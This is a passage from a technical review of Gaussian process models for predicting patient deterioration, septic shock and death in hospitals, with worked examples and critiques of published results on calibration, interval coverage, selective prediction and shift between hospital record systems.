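The GP's kernel determines how much repeated readings change the estimated risk. Suppose heart rate, in standard units, has a mean of 0 in stable patients and 1 in deteriorating patients, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A single reading of 1.5 has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, which raises the risk from 9% to 21%. If two more readings of 1.5 follow within a few minutes and the readings have a correlation of 0.9, the likelihood ratio for all three is 2.9 and the risk is 22%. A model that treated the readings as independent would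 give a ratio of 20 and a risk of 67%.

The two GPs can also differ in how much the signals vary. Suppose blood pressure has a mean of 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in stable patients and 2 in deteriorating ones. Readings of 2 and −2, taken far enough apart to be independent, average to 0, but their likelihood ratio is 5.0 and the risk is 33%.

The density covers only the recorded readings, so a patient with none has a likelihood ratio of 1 and keeps the starting risk of 9%.

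### The UCLA ward score

The best-known example is a score for ward patients at the Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center in Los Angeles. *Individualized Risk Prognosis for Critical Care Patients* describes the 2017 version, which used data from 6,094 patients admitted between March 2013 and March 2016. About 9% of them had an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The data were 21 vital signs and laboratory tests, usually recorded every one to four hours, and six facts known at admission, including age, diagnosis and hospital floor.

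The model has four patient subtypes, each with its own GPs for stable and deteriorating patients. The admission facts determine the probability that a patient belongs to each subtype, and the score is the average of the subtypes' risks, weighted by these probabilities. For instance, if there were only two subtypes, a patient with a 70% chance of belonging to one where the risk is 10% and a 30% chance of belonging to one where it is 40% would score 19%.

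The GPs are also non-stationary, meaning their settings change during the stay. The researchers divided each stay into up to 12 epochs, each with its own means and multitask kernel, and treated readings in different epochs as independent. They aligned the training records at the end, so the last epoch always ends with the transfer or discharge. Because nobody knows how close a current patient is to that point, the 2016 version of the score by Alaa and colleagues averages the risk over the possible epochs, weighted by how well each one fits the readings.

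This flexibility requires many parameters. By the 2016 paper's count, a GP for 21 variables has 253. With 12 epochs and four subtypes, modeling the deteriorating patients alone would take about 12,000 parameters, but the cohort included only about 550 of these patients. To reduce this problem in the 2016 version, the researchers discovered the subtypes among the stable patients, who were over 90% of the cohort, and then assigned the deteriorating patients to them.

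The researchers trained the 2017 version on admissions up to November 2015 and tested it on later admissions to the same hospital. Their "AUC" is the area under a curve of sensitivity against precision, so it is not comparable with the AUROCs reported elsewhere. Ranking patients at random would give an area of about 0.09.

| Method | Area under sensitivity–precision curve |
|---|---|
| UCLA score | 0.45 |
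| Earlier GP score without subtypes or epochs | 0.39 |
| Random forest | 0.36 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.29 |
| Logistic regression | 0.27 |
| Rothman index | 0.25 |
| MEWS | 0.18 |

The abstract reports gains of 20% over the Rothman index and 38% over MEWS. The table shows a matching difference of 0.20 for the Rothman index, but a difference of 0.27 for MEWS. The earlier GP score already had most of the advantage over the hospital scores, and the subtypes and epochs together added 0.06.

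At a threshold that caught half of the transferred patients with a precision of 35%, or about two false alarms for every true one, the alarm came 8 hours before the transfer. This lead time is measured from the transfer itself, and staff may have recognised some of these patients' deterioration earlier.

The 2016 paper reports the more familiar measures. Its test group was 1,191 later patients, of whom about 96 went to intensive care. The model's AUROC was 0.806, against 0.72 for the Rothman index. The table shows the number of false alarms for each true alarm.

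| Sensitivity | UCLA score | Rothman index | MEWS | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 6.9 |

Subtypes mattered more for timing in this version. Alarms came 5 hours before transfer with one subtype and 12 hours before with six, at a precision of 25%.

Neither paper reports a calibration curve or a Brier score. All 21 variables share one length-scale within an epoch. If this gives repeated readings too much weight, as in the heart rate example, the scores will be too close to 0% or 100%, and choosing an alarm threshold from the data will hide the problem.

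The 2016 model also assumes that the times of the readings contain no information about the patient's condition. Alaa, Hu and van der Schaar (2017) dropped this assumption in *Learning from Clinical Judgments*. They modelled the measurement times as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, and let the patient's hidden clinical state influence that rate. They modelled the measured values with a multitask GP whose settings change with the state. The researchers report that the model clearly outperformed the hospital's existing scores and other machine learning methods.

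### Linking the curves to a hazard

A Bayes' rule model learns which patients deteriorate at some point in their stay, but not when. Survival analysis instead models the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs among patients who have not yet had it. In a joint model, the hazard depends on the patient's underlying signal curves, and one procedure fits both the curves and the hazard. The tutorial *Extended Joint Models for Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data* (2026) gives two reasons for fitting them together: the course of a marker may affect the risk of the event, and the event may cut the marker's record short. Early joint models handled a single marker.

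Soleimani, Hensman and Saria (2017), in *Scalable Joint Models for Reliable Uncertainty-Aware Event Prediction*, built one for septic shock with ten signals, including heart rate, blood pressure, creatinine and white blood cell count. Each signal d has the underlying curve

$$f_d(t) = w_{d1}\,g_1(t) + w_{d2}\,g_2(t) + \kappa_d\,v_d(t)$$

where g₁ and g₂ are GPs that all ten signals share, one for slow trends and one for fast changes, and v_d is a GP for that signal alone. The noise follows a Student's t-distribution, which tolerates outliers better than a normal one. Rarely measured signals relied almost entirely on the shared curves. The median ratio of shared to individual weights was about 2 for heart rate and 281 for white blood cell count.

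At the time of prediction t, the hazard at a later time s is

$$\lambda(s) = \exp\Big(b + a(s-t) + \gamma^\top x + \sum_d \alpha_d\,\bar f_d(t)\Big)$$

Here x holds other facts, such as the time since the first antibiotics, and f̄_d(t) is an average of signal d's curve over the stay so far, with more weight on recent hours. The remaining letters are coefficients learned in training. The probability of the event in the next Δ hours is then

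$$H = 1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda(t)\,\frac{e^{a\Delta}-1}{a}\Big)$$

Because the hazard uses a weighted sum, a doctor can see which measurements contribute most to a prediction. For one patient who developed shock, the largest contributions to the log hazard were a low coma score (0.27), low blood oxygen (0.19) and a fast heart rate (0.13), which multiplied the hazard by 1.31, 1.21 and 1.14 respectively.

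The averages f̄_d are uncertain when readings are sparse or noisy. An average of a GP over time is normally distributed, so the log hazard is too, and H has a distribution instead of a single value. For example, if the hazard is constant over time with a median of 0.01 per hour, the median 12-hour risk is 11%. If the log hazard has a standard deviation of 0.2, the central 95% of the risk distribution runs from 8% to 16%. If the standard deviation is 1 because the patient has few readings, the range is 2% to 57%, and the mean risk rises to 16%.

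Like the spread of risks from the GP adapter, this distribution reflects gaps in the patient's own readings but not a lack of similar training patients, because the researchers used single best estimates for the hazard's coefficients. Soleimani and colleagues also criticise Alaa's approach for having no proper way to account for missing readings. This criticism is only partly fair, because a likelihood ratio does average over unmeasured values, although it does not show how much the risk might change if they were measured.

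Modeling the hazard also helps with patients whose treatment may have prevented or delayed the event. An ordinary classifier would label a treated patient who never went into shock as a true negative, whereas Soleimani's group recorded only that shock had not occurred before treatment. Of the 2,363 training patients, 113 were treated and never went into shock, and another 166 went into shock after treatment.

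To make fitting feasible, the researchers gave each GP 20 inducing points on a regular grid of times. Some patients had up to 2,500 readings of a signal. With ten such signals, the main computation for an exact GP would take about 25,000³ steps for one patient. The approximation takes about 12 million, roughly a million times fewer, and the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of signals and readings. But over a five-day stay the 20 points are six hours apart, so the fitted curves lose much of the detail in between.

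The data came from 3,151 patients in MIMIC-II, an earlier version of MIMIC, split at random into 2,363 for training and 788 for testing. Septic shock occurred in 101 of the test patients. The researchers made five predictions per patient, spread over two days, with the last one 15 minutes before shock, censoring or the end of the stay.

| Method | AUROC | Sensitivity at a 20% false positive rate |
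|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.84 | 75% |
| Same kind of GP, fitted first, mean passed to the hazard | 0.79 | 62% |
| Spline curves, fitted first | 0.78 | 61% |
| Logistic regression on four-hour averages | 0.80 | 57% |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 62% |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.80 | 59% |

The GP that passed on only its mean did no better than logistic regression on averages, so flexible curves alone did not improve prediction. The joint model's gain of 0.05 over that GP combines the effects of joint fitting, uncertainty, and a decision rule that lets the model abstain when the risk is too uncertain. The researchers drew each performance curve by trying many settings of the rule, and the joint model's version had an extra setting to vary.

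The reported standard errors, about 0.005, look too small. For an AUROC of 0.84, the usual approximation gives 0.011 even if all five predictions from a patient are independent, and 0.025 if the five carry no more information than one. Comparing methods on the same patients reduces the standard error of the difference between them, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The choice of patients also limits the result. The researchers included only those with at least two readings of each of the ten signals, because the competing methods did poorly with fewer. So they tested a model designed to handle missing readings on relatively complete records, where its advantage may have been smaller.

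### Filling gaps and classifying in one fit

Ku, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *MAGIC*, used the outcome to improve the imputation. They modelled a patient's readings of one signal as

$$y(t) = \mu_z(t) + \delta(t) + \varepsilon$$

where μ_z is the average curve for patients with outcome z, δ is the patient's own deviation from it, and ε is noise. Both curves are GPs. "Multitask" here refers to patients who share an average curve, whereas in the UCLA score it refers to signals. A logistic regression on the completed curve gives the probability of the outcome. Fitting alternates between estimating the average curves and updating the kernel settings and regression coefficients.

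For a new patient, the software first picks the more likely outcome by Bayes' rule. It then fills the gaps in the readings using that outcome's average curve and calculates the probability from the completed curve. This can reinforce the initial prediction. If a patient has a 51% probability of dying, the software fills the gaps from the average curve of those who died, and the completed curve looks like stronger evidence of death than the readings were. The software fills the training patients' gaps using the average curves for their true outcomes, which may further exaggerate the difference between the groups.

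The researchers tested two applications. One was predicting recovery from headache after a mild brain injury in 50 participants, 28 of whom improved within three months. The predictions used speaking rate and headache intensity from the first six weeks, with 72% of the scheduled recordings missing. The AUROC was 0.805, against 0.786 for the best competitor, a recurrent network designed for missing values. With 50 participants, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.06.

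The other was death in hospital, studied in a public dataset of 12,000 ICU admissions from a 2012 competition. After selecting five of 37 variables, the researchers had 2,927 eligible admissions, including 229 deaths. They drew 100 deaths and 100 survivors, trained on 70% of them, tested on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. They then repeated the analysis with all 229 deaths and an equal number of survivors.

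| Method | AUROC, 100 per group | AUROC, 229 per group |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| MAGIC with one average curve for everyone | 0.831 | 0.828 |
| Attention network for imputation, then logistic regression | 0.828 | 0.823 |
| GP with a shared average curve, then logistic regression | 0.816 | 0.822 |
| Separate GP for each patient, then logistic regression | 0.805 | 0.807 |
| Recurrent network designed for missing values | 0.806 | 0.798 |

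Using the outcome to shape the curves added 0.002, far less than the variation between random splits (0.056 in the smaller sample). It helped imputation more, reducing the mean squared error for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, from 0.0076 to 0.0047. The comparison may also slightly favour the GP methods, because the researchers used all the eligible deaths to choose the five variables, based on how well three GP methods, including MAGIC, predicted death from them.

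Ku and colleagues reported only AUROCs and imputation errors, so they did not evaluate the model's calibration or uncertainty. They acknowledge that the regression treats the filled-in values as known and may be overconfident when many readings are missing. Balancing deaths and survivors also inflates the probabilities, so a prediction of 50% corresponds to a risk of about 8% in the eligible cohort.

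### Compared with interpolating first

Li and Marlin's adapter interpolates before it classifies and requires every record to cover the same interval. But the same likelihood-ratio formula works for two hours of readings or two weeks, so it suits wards where lengths of stay vary widely.

The approaches also differ in how well they suit small cohorts. A GP with a few settings per outcome can learn from a few dozen deteriorating patients, since each supplies many readings. This is consistent with the MAGIC results, where GP methods at least matched the neural networks with 70 training patients per group. The advantage disappears when the GP has thousands of settings, as the UCLA score does. Interpolating first can also suit small cohorts if the classifier is simple. In the smaller sample, a GP with a shared average curve followed by logistic regression was only 0.017 behind MAGIC. The Duke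 network, by contrast, trained on about 39,000 admissions.

Bayes' rule makes it easy to adjust for a different event rate. If readings in each outcome group have the same distribution at another hospital but only 3% of patients deteriorate, only π needs to change. A likelihood ratio of 10 then gives a risk of 24% instead of 50%. A classifier needs a similar correction to its intercept, and a network with many inputs may depend on the old rate in less obvious ways.

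The main weakness of the Bayes' rule approach is that it is sensitive to a wrong kernel. If the three heart rate readings have a correlation of 0.9 but the kernel sets it to 0.5, the computed risk is 31% instead of 22%, and the error grows with more readings. A classifier trained on interpolated curves can partly compensate because it learns from actual outcomes how much weight to give the curves. The joint model can do the same through its hazard coefficients, but the width of its risk distribution still depends on the kernel.

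Ku's group tested the effect of a wrong kernel in simulations. When the true curves were rougher than the fitted kernel allowed, the AUROC barely changed with 70% of values missing (0.970 against 0.974 with the right kernel). With 90% missing, the wrong kernel lowered the AUROC from 0.855 to 0.771 and raised the imputation error from 2.0 to 5.0. A kernel that was too rough improved the results. This favours rougher kernels for sparse laboratory values, but the simulations measured only ranking and imputation, and a wrong kernel can distort the predicted risks well before it changes the order of the patients.

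## Testing whether the uncertainty carries information

GP models in intensive care produce predicted risks, intervals for vital signs and laboratory values, and a variance for each patient, and each output needs its own test. Calibration tests compare predicted risks with how often the outcome occurs, and coverage tests count how many later readings fall inside their intervals. A test of the variance has to establish whether it provides information beyond the predicted risk.

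Researchers often test whether uncertainty estimates carry information by withholding the patients with the most uncertain predictions and measuring performance on the rest, which is called selective prediction. This test can mislead when the outcome is yes or no, because performance can improve even for a model that has no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In a study from Leipzig, withholding the patients on whom several neural networks disagreed most raised the AUROC, but most of the gain disappeared once the researchers compared patients with similar predicted risks. There appears to be no published test of this kind on a GP.

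### Calibration of the predicted risk

A calibration test needs patients the model was not trained on, with all of a patient's stays on the same side of the split. The researcher computes each patient's predicted risk, averaged over the latent distribution, and then the calibration intercept, slope and curve. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the test patients gives a range for each result. If the researcher corrects the predictions first, for example by fitting a new slope, the correction has to be fitted on separate patients.

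Even a good result cannot show that the predicted risk is right for each patient. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) defines a person's risk as the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values. This probability can change when a model adds a predictor, and a hospital observes only whether the event happened.

A model can also be well calibrated even if its variances are meaningless. One that predicts the unit's death rate for every patient is perfectly calibrated in that unit, whatever variances it gives.

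### Coverage of intervals for readings

Coverage is the share of new readings that fall inside their predicted intervals, so about 95 in 100 should fall inside 95% intervals. To measure it, researchers fit the GP to each patient's readings up to some time, predict the later ones and count how many fall inside their intervals. Hiding readings at random is an easier test, because the GP can then use readings on both sides of each gap.

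Intervals tested against readings must include measurement noise. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 0.1, the GP's standard deviation just after a reading is 0.30 for the true value and 0.44 for a repeat reading. A 95% interval based on 0.30 would contain only 82% of repeat readings.

It also matters whether the coverage percentage refers to single readings or whole records. If a patient has five later readings and each has an independent 90% chance of falling inside its interval, all five fall inside only 59% of the time. Researchers should also report the width of the intervals, since wide enough intervals can reach any coverage. Breaking the results down by variable, patient group and hours since the last reading shows where the intervals fail.

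Coverage tests apply to readings but not to an individual's risk. If a model gives a patient a risk between 8% and 16%, we can't check that range against whether the patient died or survived.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues, 2025) tested a deep kernel GP on brain scans rather than intensive care data. Like intensive care measurements, the scans were irregularly timed, because the 2,200 participants in two studies of ageing and Alzheimer's disease came in at different times. The model used each person's first visit to predict the later volumes of the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and of the fluid-filled ventricles. The researchers aimed for prediction bands that contained a person's whole later record 90% of the time.

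The deep kernel GP's own bands contained noticeably more than 90% of the records, so they were too wide. Bands from three neural network methods (quantile regression, dropout and bootstrap resampling) contained too few. The researchers then applied conformal prediction, which sets the width of the bands from a model's errors on held-out people. For each held-out person i, they computed

$$R_i = \max_t \frac{|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\sigma_t}$$

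where ŷ_t is the prediction at visit t and σ_t is its standard deviation. With about 396 held-out people and a 90% target, R is the 358th smallest of these scores, and the new band is ŷ_t ± Rσ_t. This brought every model close to 90% and made the GP's bands narrower.

The correction guarantees coverage only on average, and only if new patients come from the same population as the held-out ones. Coverage was below target for several groups, including people with mild cognitive impairment, Asian participants and people with two copies of a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. Computing R separately within each group fixed this. At a 90% target, each group needs at least nine held-out people, and with only nine, R is the largest score.

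Good coverage did not make the bands much more useful for picking out individuals. The researchers tried to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease, using either the predicted rate of shrinkage or the fastest rate within the band. With the corrected dropout model, using the fastest rate raised the share of future cases found from 74.0% to 91.5%, a gain of 17.5 percentage points that the abstract presents as 17.5% more high-risk people. Precision fell from 43.2% to 39.5%. In a cohort with 258 future cases and 462 stable people, that means about 45 more correct flags and 110 more false ones. The F1 score barely changed, from 0.546 to 0.552, and a lower threshold on the ordinary prediction might have had much the same effect.

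Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting*, forecast five or six signals up to three steps ahead, with 95% intervals, on two intensive care datasets. One had readings every minute from 121 MIMIC patients, and the other had hourly readings from 2,485 patients in the 2012 PhysioNet competition. They included a sparse GP as a comparison method but used its standard deviation only to scale conformal intervals, so the study does not measure the coverage of the GP's own intervals.

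The best methods on both datasets estimated uncertainty from a second network's error in reconstructing the patient's recent readings. They beat the GP on a score that combines coverage, width and how far the intervals missed. However, the GP was a weak baseline because it used 39 randomly chosen inducing points for 38,769 training examples in MIMIC and 103 for 11,608 in PhysioNet.

The septic shock study by Lerner and colleagues, described earlier, provides more direct evidence from intensive care. The gap in coverage between its model and a simpler GP suggests that the choice of GP can matter a great deal.

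### Why the intervals go wrong

A GP's intervals are exact only if the kernel and noise model are right. Three common shortcuts break this condition.

Most software fixes the kernel's settings at their best-fitting values and ignores the uncertainty about them. If the software estimates a signal's variance from five widely spaced readings with a known average, a 95% interval based on that estimate contains only 89% of new readings.

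Sharing the settings between patients solves this problem but can make the intervals too wide for some patients and too narrow for others. Suppose blood pressure has a standard deviation of 0.5 in half the patients and 1.5 in the other half. With a shared standard deviation of about 1.12, the 95% interval for a patient with no recent readings extends 2.19 either side of the average. It contains nearly all the readings from the steadier patients but only 86% of those from the more variable patients. Overall coverage is 93%, which looks acceptable despite the low coverage in the second group.

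The usual model assumes normally distributed noise, but bedside readings contain artefacts from causes such as a slipped sensor or a flushed line. If one reading in 20 is an artefact with five times the usual spread, the fitted standard deviation rises by 48%, and the 95% intervals contain 97% of readings. The 99.9% intervals contain only 98.4%, so about 16 readings in 1,000 fall outside them instead of the expected one. Intervals can therefore be too wide for ordinary use and too narrow for an alarm that responds to extreme values.

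Wang and colleagues found that forecast errors were further from a normal distribution in the minute-by-minute data than in the hourly data (test statistic 2.4 versus 1.5). This is weak evidence because the statistic tends to grow with the number of readings, and because they applied it to the absolute size of the errors, which cannot be normally distributed.

Sparse approximations can also distort the intervals. If there are too few inducing points to follow the signal, the fitting procedure tends to treat the missed variation as noise. For instance, if the true noise variance is 0.1 and the inducing points miss variation with a variance of 0.3, the estimated noise variance rises towards 0.4, which doubles the width of the intervals where readings are plentiful. The random cosine functions in SNGP can instead make the intervals too narrow, as in the test where its error bars narrowed in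 a region without data.

Conformal prediction multiplies all the GP's standard deviations by the same number. This can correct the average width of the intervals, whichever shortcut caused the error, but it cannot correct which patients get the wider intervals.

### The trap in selective prediction

For a yes-or-no outcome, a common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted risk p:

$$H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

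The entropy of a predicted risk p is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.69, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Because entropy depends only on p, it can be calculated for any risk score, even a simple one that gives no uncertainty estimate. Withholding predictions for the patients with the highest entropy only removes those with risks nearest 50%, as with the uncertainty score in the UNITE study.

The effect on the AUROC depends on where the patients' risks lie. The table describes 1,000 invented patients, of whom 132 die. One model predicts the true risk in each group. The other learned from data in which the patients who died had been copied until they made up half the total, which multiplied the odds of death by 6.6.

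| Group | Patients | Deaths | Risk, calibrated model | Risk, model trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 600 | 12 | 2% | 12% |
| Medium risk | 200 | 30 | 15% | 54% |
| High risk | 200 | 90 | 45% | 84% |

Both models rank the patients identically and have an AUROC of 0.846. Suppose a researcher excludes the 200 patients with the highest entropy under each model. For the model trained on balanced data, these are the medium-risk patients, and the AUROC rises to 0.862. For the calibrated model, they are the high-risk patients, and the AUROC falls to 0.745. The model trained on balanced data is badly calibrated but appears to have the better uncertainty estimates, although both models' estimates contain the same information about each patient.

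Other measures, such as accuracy, can change in the opposite direction. At a 50% cut-off, the calibrated model predicts survival for everyone, and its accuracy rises from 86.8% to 94.8% when the researcher withholds the high-risk group. Withholding high-entropy patients raises any calibrated model's accuracy on the remaining patients at that cut-off, because patients with risks near 50% are the hardest to classify.

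*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* shows how large the effect can be. The researchers ranked 1,242 test patients by entropy, withheld between 0% and 99% of them, and averaged the AUROC over all these shares. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.819 on all patients but averaged only 0.659. Dividing all its log odds by the same number, a standard way to improve calibration, gave an average of 0.657, as expected, since the division doesn't change the order of patients by entropy.

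The study's own method averaged 0.857, and its AUROC on all patients was 0.835. Its training penalised confident predictions on deliberately corrupted records and on patients whose X-rays and records seemed not to match. This may have made it better at identifying unusual patients. But the ranking used only the predicted risk, and moving the risks relative to 50% can change the average considerably, as in the invented example. The average also includes results from as few as 12 patients, those left when the researchers withheld 99%.

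### Disagreement also follows the risk

Entropy includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. To isolate the epistemic part, researchers compare several versions of each prediction, from an ensemble of networks or from draws of a GP's latent function. Mutual information is the entropy of the average risk minus the average entropy of the versions. It is zero when all the versions agree, even if they all predict a 50% risk.

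But mutual information also depends on the risk. For a logistic link and a small spread between versions, it is approximately

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

where f is the log odds. If the versions' log odds have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mutual information is about 0.031 for a patient with a 50% risk and 0.006 for one with a 5% risk. Ranking patients by mutual information can therefore come close to ranking them by entropy.

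*Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* (2026), a radiotherapy study, reports that in two groups of patients both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were highest at predicted risks of about 50% and fell towards 0% and 100%. Excluding the patients with the most uncertain predictions increased the model's net benefit, a standard measure of its usefulness for decisions, among the rest. However, the predicted risk alone might have identified many of the same patients.

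### The Leipzig test

Lindenmeyer and colleagues designed their 2024 study to separate disagreement from risk. They tested two kinds of transformer on the MIMIC-III mortality task. One was an ensemble of the 33 best models from a search over different sizes. The other was a single Bayesian transformer with probability distributions on the weights of two layers near the output. Neither contained a GP. Both ranked patients well and gave well-calibrated risks.

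For each patient, the researchers computed the entropy, the mutual information and the variance of the log odds between versions. They withheld the half of the patients with the highest values and measured the change in AUROC. They then repeated the comparison among patients of similar predicted risk. This version of the test takes four steps:

1. Sort the test patients into narrow bins by predicted risk.
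2. Within each bin, rank the patients by disagreement.
3. Withhold the half with the most disagreement from every bin, so that the remaining patients have nearly the same spread of risks as the full group.
4. Compare the AUROC with its value for all patients.

The table shows the change in AUROC after withholding half the patients.

| Patients withheld by | Ensemble | Bayesian transformer |
|---|---|---|
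| Entropy | +0.075 | +0.073 |
| Mutual information | +0.056 | +0.037 |
| Variance of log odds | −0.056 | −0.092 |
| Mutual information, within risk bins | +0.014 | +0.002 |
| Variance of log odds, within risk bins | +0.006 | −0.003 |

Entropy gave the largest gain in AUROC, although it does not measure disagreement between the versions. Mutual information gave a smaller gain, at least three quarters of which disappeared within risk bins. Withholding patients by the variance of the log odds lowered the AUROC, because the versions disagreed most on that scale about patients with very high or very low risks, who were the easiest cases. Within risk bins, withholding by this variance had almost no effect.

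The researchers argue that their models underestimate epistemic uncertainty because nothing in training makes the networks differ where there are no data. When they removed clusters of points from a simple dataset, the trained network drew nearly straight lines across the gaps. If every network in an ensemble does this, they agree where they should not. The researchers consider this especially dangerous for patients whose readings are individually ordinary but unfamiliar in combination.

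The study is strong evidence that the gain from mutual information came mostly from the predicted risk. The near-zero results within risk bins are weaker evidence that the disagreement was useless, because all the patients came from one hospital's database and the test half may have contained few unusual ones. Correct uncertainty estimates could also produce a result near zero, which matters when applying the test to a GP.

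### What is known about Gaussian processes

The Leipzig group recommended kernel-based methods, including deep GPs and SNGP. It has since tested SNGP on predicting delirium, death in hospital among intensive care patients, and death from prostate cancer. According to Blattmann and colleagues, SNGP detected unfamiliar patients better than an ensemble did in the delirium study. Neither of the other two studies compared patients with the same predicted risk.

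Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could detect artificially altered patient records in MIMIC-III, and SNGP missed fewer than an ensemble. This is evidence about detecting unfamiliar records, but it doesn't show whether predicted risks are less reliable for real patients with a large variance. They also note that MIMIC records consist largely of frequent, repetitive readings such as heart rate, so swapping some of these between patients may barely change a record.

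The prostate cancer study by Blattmann and colleagues comes closer. The average penalty for poor predictions rose as SNGP's variance increased, but fell as the uncertainty of an ensemble and a Bayesian network increased.

The researchers attribute the reversed results to how networks learn. The variance of a network's log odds is roughly proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a risk of 50% and 51 at 2%. The ensemble and the Bayesian network therefore gave the highest uncertainty estimates for men with extreme risks, whose outcomes are the easiest to predict.

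SNGP's better result could also be partly due to differences in the men's risk. Only 7% of the men died of prostate cancer, so high-risk men were probably rarer in the training data and had larger variances. Their outcomes are also harder to predict: even with perfect calibration, the average penalty is 0.20 at a risk of 5% and 0.67 at 40%. Comparing men with similar predicted risks would have separated the two explanations.

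The group's synthetic dataset provides better evidence. The researchers varied the frequency of the outcome along one axis and the density of training points along the other, so the two were unrelated. SNGP's variance followed the density and was almost unaffected by how unpredictable the outcome was, whereas the other models' uncertainty followed the unpredictability. SNGP can therefore distinguish sparse training data from an unpredictable outcome when there are two features, but hospital records have many more, and the network may discard some of them.

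The researchers also state that a GP's variance depends only on closeness to the training data, which is exactly true for regression with a fixed kernel. In a GP classifier, the variance also depends on the risk, because low-risk survivors add little information. With a logistic link, the variance in a region with n similar patients at risk p is roughly 1/(n·p(1 − p)), and the same p(1 − p) factor distorted the networks' estimates. GPs, like ensembles, therefore need a test that accounts for the risk.

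### A test that suits a Gaussian process

The Leipzig procedure cannot distinguish a GP whose variance is correct from one whose variance is useless. A GP with a correct variance already uses it when averaging over the latent function, so of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 25%, about 25 die whether their variances are small or large. Withholding the patients with large variances from each risk bin would then leave the AUROC unchanged on average, as it would if the variance were useless. A clear gain in AUROC would show that the variance identifies patients whose predicted risks are wrong, and that the averaging had not fully corrected those risks.

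Comparing patients with the same latent mean avoids this problem. In the earlier example, a latent mean of −1.5 gave a predicted risk of 9% with a variance of 0.25 and 25% with a variance of 4. If the variance is right, about 9% of the low-variance patients and 25% of the high-variance patients will die, whereas if it carries no information, the death rate will be the same in both groups.

To use a whole cohort, a researcher can fit a probit regression of the outcome on the latent mean alone, using separate patients, and then compare its predictions with the GP's on the test patients, using the Brier score or the average logarithmic penalty. If the GP's predictions are no better, its variance has not improved them. This comparison needs a suitable prior mean. With a prior mean of zero, the GP moves predictions for unfamiliar patients towards 50%, and it could score worse than the regression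 even if it correctly identified those patients as unfamiliar.

Another test checks the variance against what happens when the model gets more data. The researcher fits the GP to half the training patients, records each test patient's latent mean μ and variance σ², and then fits it again to all of them. If the model is right, then on average

$$\mathrm{E}\big[(\mu_{\text{all}}-\mu_{\text{half}})^2\big] = \sigma^2_{\text{half}}-\mathrm{E}\big[\sigma^2_{\text{all}}\big]$$

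If adding training data reduces the latent variance for a group of patients from 1.0 to 0.4, their latent means should typically move by about √0.6, or 0.77. If they typically move by 2, the GP was overconfident, and if they move by 0.1, it was too cautious. Sorting patients by expected change and comparing it with the actual change shows whether the variance identifies the predictions most likely to change with more data. The test doesn't need the test patients' outcomes, so it works even when few of them die. With a deep kernel, retraining the network on the larger dataset also changes its features, and the test then includes the effect of those changes, which the GP's variance doesn't account for.

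Neither test covers every kind of epistemic uncertainty. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* divides it into estimation uncertainty from limited data, model uncertainty from the choice of model, and applicability uncertainty from using the model in a particular setting. A GP's latent variance mainly describes estimation uncertainty for a given kernel. Refitting with different kernels and comparing the predicted risks gives some idea of model uncertainty. Assessing applicability uncertainty requires data from the setting where the hospital plans to use the model.

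## Testing the model in a later period or another hospital

Advocates expect a GP to stay calibrated in a later period or another hospital, because its larger variance for unfamiliar patients makes the predicted risks less extreme. An ordinary neural network might make confident but wrong predictions for the same patients.

The main evidence is one experiment on MIMIC-III. After a change of record system, a deep kernel model was better calibrated than a neural network, but it still badly underestimated the risk of death. The model's variance can also miss changes in a hospital's treatments or testing habits, because it responds only to changes that move patients away from the training data.

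### A change of record system

In 2008, the Boston hospital behind MIMIC replaced its intensive care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision. Rios and Abu-Hanna used the switch to test their deep kernel model of death in hospital. They trained it on 9,646 CareVue stays, used another 1,763 to choose settings, and tested it on 7,689 MetaVision stays from 2008 to 2012. They excluded patients who appeared in both systems. They compared the model with a BiLSTM, the same recurrent network with an ordinary output layer in place of the GP. They then repeated the experiment with both periods mixed, so that there was no shift between training and test data.

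| | GP, later period | BiLSTM, later period | GP, no shift | BiLSTM, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (mean of ten runs) | 0.746 ± 0.014 | 0.739 ± 0.028 | 0.847 ± 0.005 | 0.851 ± 0.004 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.373 | 0.386 | 0.454 | 0.478 |
| Brier score | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.66 | 1.97 | −0.07 | −0.36 |
| Calibration slope | 0.712 | 0.538 | 1.177 | 0.802 |
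| Average of p(1 − p) | 0.061 | 0.025 | 0.089 | 0.081 |

Both models performed much worse on the later patients than on CareVue patients held back from training, for whom their AUROCs were about 0.86. In the later period, the GP's AUROC was 0.007 higher than the BiLSTM's, which is less than the variation between training runs, and the BiLSTM had the larger area under the precision-recall curve. These results therefore weakly support the abstract's statement that discrimination improved.

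The difference in calibration is larger. About 13% of the later patients died, so a model that predicted 13% for everyone would have a Brier score of 0.112. The BiLSTM barely improved on that, and the GP did somewhat better. The GP's calibration slope was also closer to 1 and its intercept closer to 0.

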